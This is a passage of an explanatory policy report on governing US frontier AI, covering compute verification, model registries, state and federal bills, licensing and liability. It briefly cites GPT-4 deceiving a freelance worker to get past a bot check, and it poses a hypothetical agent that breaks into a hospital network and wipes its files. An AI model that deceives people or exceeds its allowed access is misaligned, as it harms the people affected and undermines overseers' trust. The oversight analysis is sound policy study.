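Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and uses about 4,000 of them for a year on a forbidden run, which at full speed comes to 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so about 95% of the 4,000 will take at least one in any 30 days. The chance q that inspecting a randomly chosen chip reveals the run is therefore about 0.04 × 0.95 = 0.038. A 90% chance of catching the run requires about 59 inspections, close to Shavit's figure of 60 a year. A run the size of GPT-3 would occupy only ten of the company's chips, and a 90% chance of catching it would require about 24,300 inspections.

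Shavit also estimated how many inspectors worldwide enforcement would need. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take some 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, that would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate applies to runs at least twice as large as the legal limit, because weights copied before a run crosses the limit do not prove a violation.

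The scheme was still a design, with several unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Firmware could not reliably distinguish training from other heavy computing such as climate modelling, so some chips would need an exemption. Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would cost as much as the original, and developers would not want to show inspectors their data. But a working version would let a regulator check a developer's figures without trusting the developer or its cloud provider, which a simple register cannot do.

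### Training runs

Anthropic made the most detailed proposal for registering training runs in its June 2023 comment to the NTIA. It suggested 10²⁶ FLOP as a "plausible bar for now". The filing would cover the model's specifications, the safety plans, the total compute, the procedures for monitoring and halting the run, and the names of the people responsible.

The filing would go to a body in the developer's home government, though Anthropic did not say which body. A company's agreement to register could be public, but the contents of the filing would be secret, protected by law from disclosure and safeguarded against theft and espionage.

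At first, the authority could read filings but not act on them. Anthropic said a government could explore further measures, including safety checks on large new runs, on-site or remote monitoring, a register of transfers and uses of advanced chips, and action against developers who did not comply. These measures would turn the register into a system of supervision. Anthropic did not commit itself to them, and warned that such a system should not damage American competitiveness.

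The threshold was too high to be of much use at first. No known model crossed it before Grok-3, so the register might have had no entries for more than a year.

In the same comment, Anthropic itself argued that compute is a poor basis for regulation because rules based mainly on it would cover too much or too little. It said governments should look at what a model can do. They cannot do this for a register of planned runs, because there is no model to test until training is under way.

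### Models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) proposed registering the models themselves. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published the article. Carnegie's president, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, wrote it with Gillian Hadfield, a University of Toronto professor who had advised OpenAI since 2018, and Tim O'Reilly, who ran a technology publishing company.

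Under the proposal by Hadfield and colleagues, developers of models at or slightly above GPT-4's level would have to describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data. The register could start in a secure office at the Department of Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security, which would keep the filings confidential but could share some information with the public. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted this with the draft European AI Act, which would have put details of such models in a public database.

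Hadfield and colleagues proposed making it illegal to deploy or use an unregistered model. Business customers would then have a reason to ask for proof of registration, which would help the government enforce the rule. They also expected the rule to separate companies willing to follow a simple requirement from those worth investigating.

They presented registration as a first step, which governments could follow with licensing if they found it necessary. But the scheme already included one of the powers of a licensing authority. If a developer filed inadequate or deceptive information, the office could revoke its registration and make using its model illegal, though it had no power to do this on the grounds that a model was dangerous.

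*AI Model Registries* (2024), written with Cuéllar and O'Reilly, discussed the idea at greater length and called for national governments to set up centralised databases of frontier models.

The table compares the 2023 schemes.

| Scheme | Who reports | What | When | Who may see it | What the authority could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy | Parties to a chip sale | Owner; the register would also hold location, use and cluster size | When chips change hands | Not specified | Identify who is able to train large models |
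| Egan and Heim | Cloud providers | Customer's identity, owners and purpose | As the customer nears the threshold | The provider; the government for high-risk customers | Make the provider refuse service |
| Shavit | Chip owners | Hashes of weights, training transcripts | During and after training | Inspectors, ideally without seeing the data itself | Prove that a run broke the rules |
| Anthropic | Developers | Planned run, risk assessment, halting procedures | Before training | A government body, in confidence | Learn of the run; other powers left for later |
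| Hadfield and colleagues | Developers | Size, methods, data, known capabilities | Before deployment | A government office, mostly in confidence | Strike off a model after a false or inadequate filing |

### Whether an agency could use the filings

Cuéllar also co-wrote the most thorough criticism of such schemes, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, with Guha, Lawrence and others. The paper examined whether American agencies could carry out the main proposals for regulating AI. It distinguished registration from disclosure, in which a company informs the public instead of the government.

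Companies collect the information for a register themselves, so an agency's main expense is checking whether it is true. Some claims about an AI model can be checked only through a detailed audit, and the agency may have neither the staff nor the legal power to carry one out.

Compliance with a register can be poor when agencies do not enforce it, as clinical trials in the United States show. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to report their results to a federal database, and those who report late can be fined thousands of dollars a day. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of sampled trials had broken the reporting rules. The responsible agencies had been reluctant to impose penalties.

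The essay also warned that an agency could receive more filings than it could read. Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, already hosted over 120,000 of them in 2023. This is a good argument against a low threshold, but not against the thresholds chosen by Anthropic and by Hadfield and colleagues. Only about 30 notable models are projected to be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and a small office could read that many filings. It would have more trouble hiring people who could tell whether a developer had tested its model properly, since most of them work for the developers.

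An honest filing can also go out of date, since a developer can make a model more capable after registering it. Some forms require information that nobody has. Developers may be unable to predict a general-purpose model's effects, and researchers still disagree about how to explain a model's output.

Companies may object that reporting exposes trade secrets. Anthropic also warned that leaked details of training runs could speed up competition between developers or between hostile states. Confidential filing reduces these risks but leaves fewer people to catch false statements. Guha and colleagues note that financial disclosure works partly because shareholders can sue over false statements and analysts interpret the documents for everyone else. If only an agency can read a register, the agency has to check and interpret the filings itself. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley preferred a public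 database.

The register would also be a target for spies. Hadfield and colleagues limited the damage a leak could do by excluding weights and training data, but the locations of clusters and descriptions of training methods would still be valuable to a rival government. A register that listed only companies and their owners would be much less useful to spies, but the authority would learn very little from it about the risks of any model.

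Guha and colleagues thought governments should concentrate on detecting new risks as they appear, for instance by requiring reports when something goes wrong. Medical device makers in the United States already have to register, and they must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. Regulators can learn from these reports about device failures they didn't predict.

### Executive Order 14110 and the state laws

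President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies developing, or planning to develop, a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government about their training activities, how they protected those activities, who held the model's weights, and the results of safety tests.

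The order also required companies to report the location and total power of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which is 100,000 H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. The owner of the 32,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would have had to report a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP but not the cluster itself, which is less than a third of the reportable size.

The order required the Commerce Department to propose a rule under which American cloud providers would report foreign customers who trained large models. Egan and Heim's checks would have applied to American customers as well. The department published draft rules for cloud providers and for the developers' reports in 2024, but had finished neither when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Congress had not written the reporting duty into law, so the president could end it by revoking the order.

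The states then passed laws that rely on publication and incident reports. Under California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, anyone who deploys a new model above the compute threshold must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers above the law's revenue limit must also publish their framework for managing catastrophic risks and summarize their risk assessments in each model report. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

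All developers above the compute threshold must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, for instance if they lose control of a model and somebody is hurt. If there is an imminent danger to life, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

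Neither state requires developers to give notice before they start training. Their laws are closer to the incident reporting that Guha and colleagues favoured than to the registers proposed in 2023. An authority that relies on these laws will usually learn about a model when the developer releases it or when something goes wrong.

### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is now considering a federal version. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of *The Great American AI Act* (2026). According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the 269-page draft also covered the workforce, cybersecurity and research. Its section on frontier models included disclosure duties, outside audits and whistleblower protections.

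A bipartisan AI draft would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four other members introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives. It turned one part of the draft into legislation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The bill's duties increase with the size of the company:

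| Developer | Who it covers | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Public report on each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending, both over three years | Registration; published safety framework; annual compliance audit |
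| Very large frontier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending, both over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

Under the bill, "registration" applies to companies rather than models. A large frontier developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file with a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The statement would list the company's names and addresses, contact people and main owners. A privately held company would have to list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or who held one in the previous five years. The company would pay a fee and renew the statement every year, and the Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies that had filed.

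This register would contain little information useful to a spy, and the office would need few staff to maintain it. The register would show who is responsible for these models, which was one of the questions Hadfield and colleagues had raised. But the statement would contain nothing about a model's size, training or abilities, and the reporting section does not require notice of a planned training run. The penalty for failing to register is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, for companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. Each breach of the other reporting duties can cost up to $1 million a day.

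The government would get information about individual models in other ways. A developer could remove trade secrets and security details from its public reports, but it would have to explain each removal in general terms and send the Under Secretary the full text. This partly settles the argument over secrecy, because outsiders could read most of a report and the government all of it. Large developers would also report, normally every three months, on the catastrophic risks of models they used only internally.

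Outside auditors would do much of the checking that Guha and colleagues doubted an agency could do. Each year, every large developer would hire an auditor to check whether the developer had followed its own safety framework. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. However, a company with a weak framework could pass the audit by following it.

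For very large developers, the bill adds an independent verification organisation, which would judge whether the framework was good enough by assessing whether a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks. The government would license these organisations, but not the developers. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This would give the verifier a reason to be strict with the company paying it. The verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

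A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use (*Section-by-Section Summary*, Rep. Trahan's office, 2026). A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. None of the registers proposed in 2023 included such a detailed procedure for acting on what the authority learned.

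The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute and spending thresholds but not lower them. If better algorithms made models below 10²⁶ FLOP dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

The bill would also stop states from imposing new transparency, audit or incident-reporting duties on developers for catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law this clause targets. State attorneys general could still choose to receive the federal incident and risk reports and sue developers who broke the rules. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, the last step listed in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

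## Licensing: permission before training or release

The groups that proposed licensing in 2023 agreed that developers should need an authority's consent in advance, but they disagreed about which activity should require it. They left many practical details for later.

### What would need a licence

A government could license the developer itself, as it does a bank. The developer could then launch new models without seeking approval for each one, but the regulator might never examine a model that turned out to be dangerous. Regulators would also be slow to withdraw the licence, because that would close the whole business.

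Regulators who license each training run must decide before there is a model to test, but if they require a licence only for release, someone could already have stolen the model by the time they decide.

The government could also license data centres. They are large and hard to hide, and the rules would cover every developer that rented space in one. Inspectors would learn about security and customers but little about what a particular model can do. Licensing particular uses, such as sorting job applicants or controlling a power grid, suits harms that depend on the setting. It would do little to stop a criminal from using a general-purpose model to plan an attack, because the criminal would not apply for a licence.

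| Proposal | What would need permission | Who would give it |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, April 2023 | Deploying a high-risk system | An accredited auditor |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, May 2023 | "Any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" | A new agency |
| Microsoft, May 2023 | Highly capable models, and the data centres that run them | A new agency |
| Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Frontier models | A regulator |
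| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Wide deployment, and possibly development | A government authority |
| Center for AI Policy, October 2023 | Developing or deploying a new frontier model | A federal office |
| Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, October 2023 | Advanced general-purpose AI, and high-risk uses of narrower systems | A federal oversight body |
| Center for AI Policy, April 2024 | Hardware, training, possession of weights, and deployment | A new agency |

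Altman's "effort" could mean a company or a single project. Microsoft's *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* (2023) was more specific. Developers of highly capable models would notify the government of large training runs, assess the risks, and have internal and external experts test the model before release. They could then run the licensed model only in a licensed data centre. Microsoft, which owns many data centres, would have needed both kinds of licence.

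Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute wanted a body similar to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to run their licensing system. That agency is an odd model for licensing because it does not approve cars before they go on sale. American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the agency later tests some of those vehicles and can order recalls.

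### The conditional case in *Frontier AI Regulation*

Anderljung and colleagues treated a licence as the strictest of several ways to make developers follow safety standards. The mildest was voluntary certification, which they expected would not be enough on its own. A supervisory authority could go further by investigating developers, publicly naming and fining those that broke the rules and, in serious cases, barring them from the market. These penalties follow a violation, whereas a licence would require the developer to show that it met the standards before it went ahead.

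Their main version would require a license for wide deployment, much as a company can sell a medicine only after proper testing. They doubted this would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can take a model before its release. Developers also let their own staff and paid testers use models early, which blurs the line between development and deployment. A company might also keep a model private permanently and sell the inventions it produces with it.

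A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. Such a licence would have precedents in the United States, where anyone testing an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens have to register, pass a security assessment and accept inspections.

The paper considered licences justified only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other rules seemed inadequate. Anderljung and colleagues warned that requiring them for the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They wanted governments to first fund better standards and tests and recruit expert staff. They also warned that regulating too early could lock in bad rules, and that a heavy burden could slow safety research. They argued that licensing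 might be warranted if models became dangerous enough, but did not settle how dangerous that was.

### Certification by accredited auditors

Under the certification scheme the Future of Life Institute proposed in April 2023, the government would only have to accredit the auditors rather than test every model itself, which is easier for an agency with few specialists.

It also creates a market in which the developer may look for a lenient auditor. Anderljung and colleagues listed what outside testers need: experience with the most advanced models, enough access to try them as a real user would, and enough time and money. They warned that a shallow audit could give false assurance. Accreditation would help only if the government withdrew it from auditors that approved unsafe models. The FRONTIER Act would let the government do this with licensed verifiers.

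### An application under the Center for AI Policy's scheme

Larsen briefly described the Center for AI Policy's scheme in October 2023. The regulator would grant a licence if the company's planned safety and security measures were adequate for the expected risks, including deliberate misuse and misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its designers did not intend. Six months later, the group supplied most of the missing details in a draft law, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024. The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024) invited congressional offices to use any part of the draft.

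The 2024 draft requires permits for models in the top two of its four tiers. The third tier covers "high-concern" models, which either have a capability that could pose a major security risk or are at or very near the frontier. An American company planning in 2024 to train a general-purpose model more capable than any on sale would therefore need permits, even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

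Thezvi explains that the draft requires four separate permits, for hardware, training, model weights and deployment. The hardware permit covers one set of chips, so a company has to apply again if it substantially expands the cluster. The training permit covers one system with stated features. The weights permit lets the company possess the resulting weights, and the deployment permit lets it offer a final version to a specified group of users. Models that existed when the law took effect would be exempt.

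A fast-track form, less than two pages long, is available for specialised systems such as weather forecasting, fraud detection and self-driving cars. An applicant has to show that its project belongs in this group, and the company's general-purpose model clearly does not. Thezvi objected that the list was based mainly on a system's purpose, when the danger depends more on its capabilities. For example, a developer might describe a powerful model as a recommendation engine.

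For the hardware permit, the company has to explain how it will check its customers and protect the chips from hacking and theft. The training application is harder to write. The company has to state the maximum capabilities it intends the model to have, explain why these are safe, and offer a theory of how they will develop during training. It also needs a plan for what to do if the theory is wrong, which may mean stopping training, and a way to keep the model from escaping. The company bears the burden of proof, but it can offer only predictions and plans because the model isn't finished.

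Once the model exists and can be tested, the company needs evidence that it is "robustly aligned" under plausible conditions to get a deployment permit. The agency also considers whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon, hack computers, speed up AI research or copy itself. The agency can demand outside audits, break-in attempts by hired hackers, and liability insurance.

Evidence that a model will not do something dangerous is expensive to collect. Suppose that a model misbehaves on a fraction p of requests. The chance that n independent test requests reveal no misbehaviour is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, the company needs enough clean results to bring this chance down to 5%:

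n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 ÷ p

Showing that a model's failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure. If users send the model 100 million requests a day, even a rate of one in a million means 100 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, which is doubtful when some users are trying to make the model misbehave. A licensing agency could demand better evidence, but if it required certainty it would have to refuse every application.

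The agency then scores the application against criteria it updates at least once a year. The score also reflects the company's resources, reputation and ability to carry out its plans. As thezvi pointed out, a company that follows all the rules is therefore not entitled to a permit. Officials could refuse a reckless company that was good at filling in forms, but they could also favour companies they liked.

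Waiting for a review also costs money. Suppose the company has 32,000 chips, enough for a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the earlier assumptions, and could rent out each one for $2 an hour. Leaving them idle would cost about $1.5 million a day, or $138 million over a 90-day review. The company could reduce the loss by renting them out or using them for existing models.

The agency continues to monitor the company after granting the permits. If the model or its users change substantially, the company must apply again and justify approval. Otherwise, it can continue unless the agency finds a problem.

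In an emergency, the burden of proof would shift to the government, because the regulator Larsen proposed could pause a project only after identifying "a clear national security emergency". The pause would last until safeguards were in place, so in practice the company would have to satisfy the regulator that its safeguards worked before restarting.

### Why the groups wanted permission in advance

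A lawsuit comes after the harm. This works tolerably well for a faulty car, because the manufacturer can pay the victims and repair the other cars, but badly when the harm is very large or irreversible. A developer cannot recall weights that a foreign intelligence service has copied, and a company worth $10 billion cannot pay for a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Refusing permission beforehand may be the only useful remedy for such harms.

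Licensing also reduces the competitive incentive to skip testing. Suppose two companies have competing models ready on the same day, and proper testing takes three months. If only one company tests, the other has three months to win customers. Each company therefore has a reason to skip the tests, even if both would prefer a market in which everyone did them. When neither can release a model without a licence, skipping the tests gains nothing. The Center for AI Safety made this argument in its comment to the Commerce Department. Larsen similarly thought that voluntary standards would fail because companies could profit by continuing to scale up dangerous systems.

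This works only for companies that have to obey the law. A careless developer abroad could still move ahead while its American rivals waited. Larsen proposed seeking agreements with other countries and using export controls to deny advanced chips to those that refused. The case for a strict American licence therefore depends partly on how well those export controls work.

Advance permission also had public support. Anderljung and colleagues cited a January 2022 poll in which 52% of respondents supported approval of certain AI systems before release, modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Support was 70% in a later survey. These polls measured support for the general idea, and respondents did not have to choose between particular tests or accept a particular delay.

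### Could an agency do it?

A licensing agency needs a standard to judge applicants against. Guha and colleagues, who criticized licensing as well as registers, doubted that regulators could turn broad aims such as safety into measurable requirements. Anderljung and colleagues agreed that existing tests were inadequate, partly because the results often depended on the tester's skill. They cited a survey in which 98% of 51 experts agreed that leading developers should assess risks and test for dangerous capabilities before deployment, but it is much easier to agree that developers should run tests than to agree on what counts as passing.

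Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell concluded in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly. A drug is a fixed substance that a company tests for a stated purpose, whereas a model can change when someone retrains it or connects it to other software, so it is hard to say exactly what a regulator has approved. Regulators also do not know the full range of possible harms, and several companies may contribute to one product. Carpenter and Ezell did not rule out approval altogether, because better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems.

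The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, drew a more favourable lesson in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024). It argued that the FDA's power to keep a drug off the market has made companies produce information about their drugs that would not otherwise exist. On this view, a government should not wait for good tests before requiring approval, because the requirement gives companies a reason to develop them.

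The history of medicine only partly supports this argument. In 1962, when Congress began to require proof that drugs worked, researchers had been running randomised trials for more than a decade, so the law made companies use a method that already existed. In 2023 there was no such method for showing that a model was safe in all the situations where it might be used. A licence could have made companies pay for research on one, but the agency would have had to decide the first applications before such a method existed.

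Staffing was another difficulty, as it was for the registers. Anderljung and colleagues warned that a regulator which knew less than the companies could end up serving them. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would have let the new agency hire faster than usual and pay up to 150% of normal government salaries in many posts. It would also have barred from senior positions anyone who had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years. This would have reduced the risk of favouritism, but it would also have excluded many of the people who knew how to test frontier models.

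A rough calculation gives an idea of the workload. Suppose that ten companies each train two high-concern models a year and substantially change each model three times. That makes eight versions per company. If each version needs a training, a weights and a deployment permit, and each company also needs one hardware permit, the agency receives

10 × (8 × 3 + 1) = 250 applications a year

or about one every working day. If each review took six weeks, the agency would have about 29 open at any time. A well-funded office could manage that. It would be much harder if the threshold covered hundreds of developers, or if officials treated every small update as a substantial change. The licence might then become the rubber stamp that one critic of the Center for AI Policy had feared at its launch.

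Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, made a broader objection in June 2023. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argued that the cost of training a model with any given ability was falling too fast for a government to keep that ability in a few hands, and that enforcement would become steadily harder as more people could afford to train such models. They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry. They preferred to strengthen defences against attacks, for instance in computer security.

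Kapoor and Narayanan were right that a licence could not keep an ability scarce forever, but it could gain some time. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result every nine months, as in the research on thresholds, a result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take 10²⁵ in about 30 months. Falling chip prices would shorten the delay. Society could use those months to build the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan wanted, so licensing is compatible with building defences. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the first such models are and whether anybody uses the time.

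Some critics thought the government had no right to require permission at all. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the 2024 draft an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". A prior restraint is a rule that stops people from publishing something until the government approves it, and American courts rarely allow one. Duffield's objection depends on treating the training or release of a model as speech, which is more plausible for someone publishing weights than for a company switching on a data centre. Thezvi dismissed the remark as what Cato would say about any such bill, but the question would probably have reached the courts.

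### Licensing in late 2026

No American law requires a licence to train or release a frontier model. The Center for AI Policy narrowed its proposal in 2025 with a draft called the Responsible AI Act. According to the center, the draft exempted developers that spent less than $1 billion on training and required an independent audit before a developer could get a deployment permit. The exemption greatly reduced the number of likely applicants, and the audit requirement gave some of the testing to outside auditors.

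OpenAI has moved away from the agency that Altman requested in 2023. In June 2026 it published a plan to strengthen the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates advanced models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares this plan with one from Anthropic. Anthropic's plan would let the government block a deployment, while OpenAI's would not give the evaluator that power, which roughly reverses the two companies' 2023 positions.

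The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, is now the most ambitious licensing proposal. The bill (H.R. 10538 in the House) would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

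For models below that level, the bill has a licensing system. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop immediately until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had a full staff and clear rules. Any company that built or sold such systems would then need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

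Wilkins (2026) adds in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department would have full access to developers' digital and physical infrastructure and could adjust the definition of advanced AI. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and employees of companies that broke the rules could be barred from working in the industry for ten years.

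The Sanders–Casar bill's pause is much stricter than the Center for AI Policy's scheme, which exempted existing models and let other work continue while an agency considered applications. Under the bill, companies would have to stop before the department that could let them resume had opened. If a president opposed to regulation left the department without staff, the pause would continue.

The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that several employees of AI companies supported it but that it was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Democrats then won a majority in the November elections, and Wilkins reported growing interest in the bill, though it was unclear whether moderate Democrats would support it. Its sponsors will have to reintroduce it after the present Congress ends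 in January 2027, and President Trump could veto it. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, an AI safety campaign group, declined to endorse the ban and asked for "a more measured approach".

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a weaker power than licensing. Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* that developers would have to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The proposal would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on some of these risks.

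This would be a veto like the one GovAI's researchers proposed in June 2023, so officials would have to find out about the model and decide it was unsafe before they could block it. Negotiators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would shift part of the burden of proof back to the developer, but only after the secretary asked for it.

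Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that, as of mid-September, the negotiators had still not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to test the most powerful models. The laboratories already employ experts on nuclear and biological weapons, which would answer part of the objection about staffing.

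By the end of the month the talks had stopped. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. In October Cantwell published her own framework, which also included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

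While the Senate talks were under way, 20 organisations wrote to its leaders. They included the Future of Life Institute, Encode AI and the Center for AI Safety's political arm, all part of groups that had supported licensing in 2023. In the letter of 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the signatories ask for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards" set by the government, compulsory independent audits, and more examination of models before deployment, including deployment inside the company. They also want states to remain free to pass stricter laws. The letter does not mention licences or permits.

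Congress could meet these demands with a licence, or it could let developers release models without permission and punish those that broke the standards or skipped the audit. The signatories called their requests a minimum, so some of them may still favour licensing. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. But in a letter meant to influence a bill under negotiation, the three groups asked for rules and audits and left out the licence they had wanted in 2023.

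## Liability: making developers pay for harm

Courts apply liability rules only after harm has happened, and the rules require no licensing office or compute threshold. The safety groups wanted them alongside licensing, because a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to look for dangers that officials haven't thought of. In October 2023, the Center for AI Policy (CAIP) cited a September poll in which 73% of voters said AI companies should be liable for harm from the technologies they create, and 11% said they should not.

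People can already sue AI companies in the United States. The 2023 proposals would have changed what plaintiffs had to prove and whom they could hold liable.

### What an injured person has to prove

Suppose a freight company uses an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on other computers without step-by-step instructions. A software firm built the agent on a large developer's model. While looking for a delivery record, the agent breaks into a hospital's network and wipes its files, which costs the hospital $5 million. To win damages from the developer for negligence, the hospital has to prove four things:

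1. The developer owed the hospital a duty to take reasonable care.
2. The developer did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done.
3. This carelessness caused the loss, and the connection was close enough for the law to recognise.
4. The loss is of a kind for which courts award damages.

The hospital was never the developer's customer, so it is uncertain whether the developer even owed it a duty of care. According to CAIP, most states decide whether a company owes such a duty to the public by weighing several factors, and the results are hard to predict.

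Carelessness is even harder to prove. A court can compare what a surgeon did with standard medical practice, but AI developers have few settled procedures. CAIP argued that any standard specific enough to be useful could be obsolete within a few years. The evidence of what the developer did is also in the developer's own records. The hospital can demand documents once the lawsuit is under way, but it will need experts to explain them, and many of those experts work for AI companies.

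The developer can dispute causation by blaming the software firm, which gave the agent its tools, or the freight company, which gave it the task. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reported that there were still few precedents on who pays for the damage such agents do or how careful their makers have to be.

The hospital would have a weaker case against the developer if a criminal told the agent to attack. LawAI warns that courts may treat the criminal's deliberate act, or changes to the model, as a new cause that breaks the link between the developer and the harm. The hospital could then sue only the criminal, who may have no money. Its case against the developer would be stronger if the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that had tested its model for hacking ability would find it hard to deny that it was.

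Under strict liability, the hospital would not have to prove carelessness, but it would still have to prove causation and loss. American courts already apply strict liability to a few activities. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The activity has to be uncommon and put other people at serious risk even when done carefully. Training a frontier model might qualify, since only a few companies do it, but using a chatbot almost certainly would not.

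### What the two groups asked for

In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) asked for strict liability, "at a minimum", for the developers of general-purpose systems and of systems likely to perform critical functions. These developers would pay for harm to individuals, property, communities and society. The developer and the deployer (the company that puts a system to use) would be jointly and severally liable if the developer had "explicitly or implicitly authorized" the deployment.

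FLI's reason was that developers do not fully understand how these systems will behave. It cited a test in which GPT-4 deceived a freelance worker into getting it past a website's check for bots. If a system does something nobody told it to do, there may be nobody at fault under a rule based on carelessness.

The proposal set no minimum loss, so a developer would have had to pay for a $500 mistake as well as for a disaster. It also covered harm to "society", which would have been difficult to apply. A hospital can add up its losses and sue, but it is unclear who would sue over a decline in public trust, or for how much. The condition about authorisation clearly covers a business that pays for access to a model. It probably covers someone who downloads open weights under the developer's terms, but not someone who steals a model.

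CAIP's October 2023 proposal had three parts:

- Congress would impose an explicit duty of care on developers of advanced AI.
- Developers would be jointly and severally liable for tangible harm caused by advanced AI.
- A developer whose models caused more than $100 million in tangible damage, such as deaths, injuries or damage to property, would be strictly liable.

A duty of care written into law would settle the first item on the hospital's list but not the other three. The Senate draft that Stan described in September 2026 also contained such a duty. CAIP explained its version confusingly, adding that if developers "do harm the public, they must pay damages". Taken literally, that would impose strict liability for every loss and make the $100 million rule unnecessary. The group presumably meant harm caused by carelessness.

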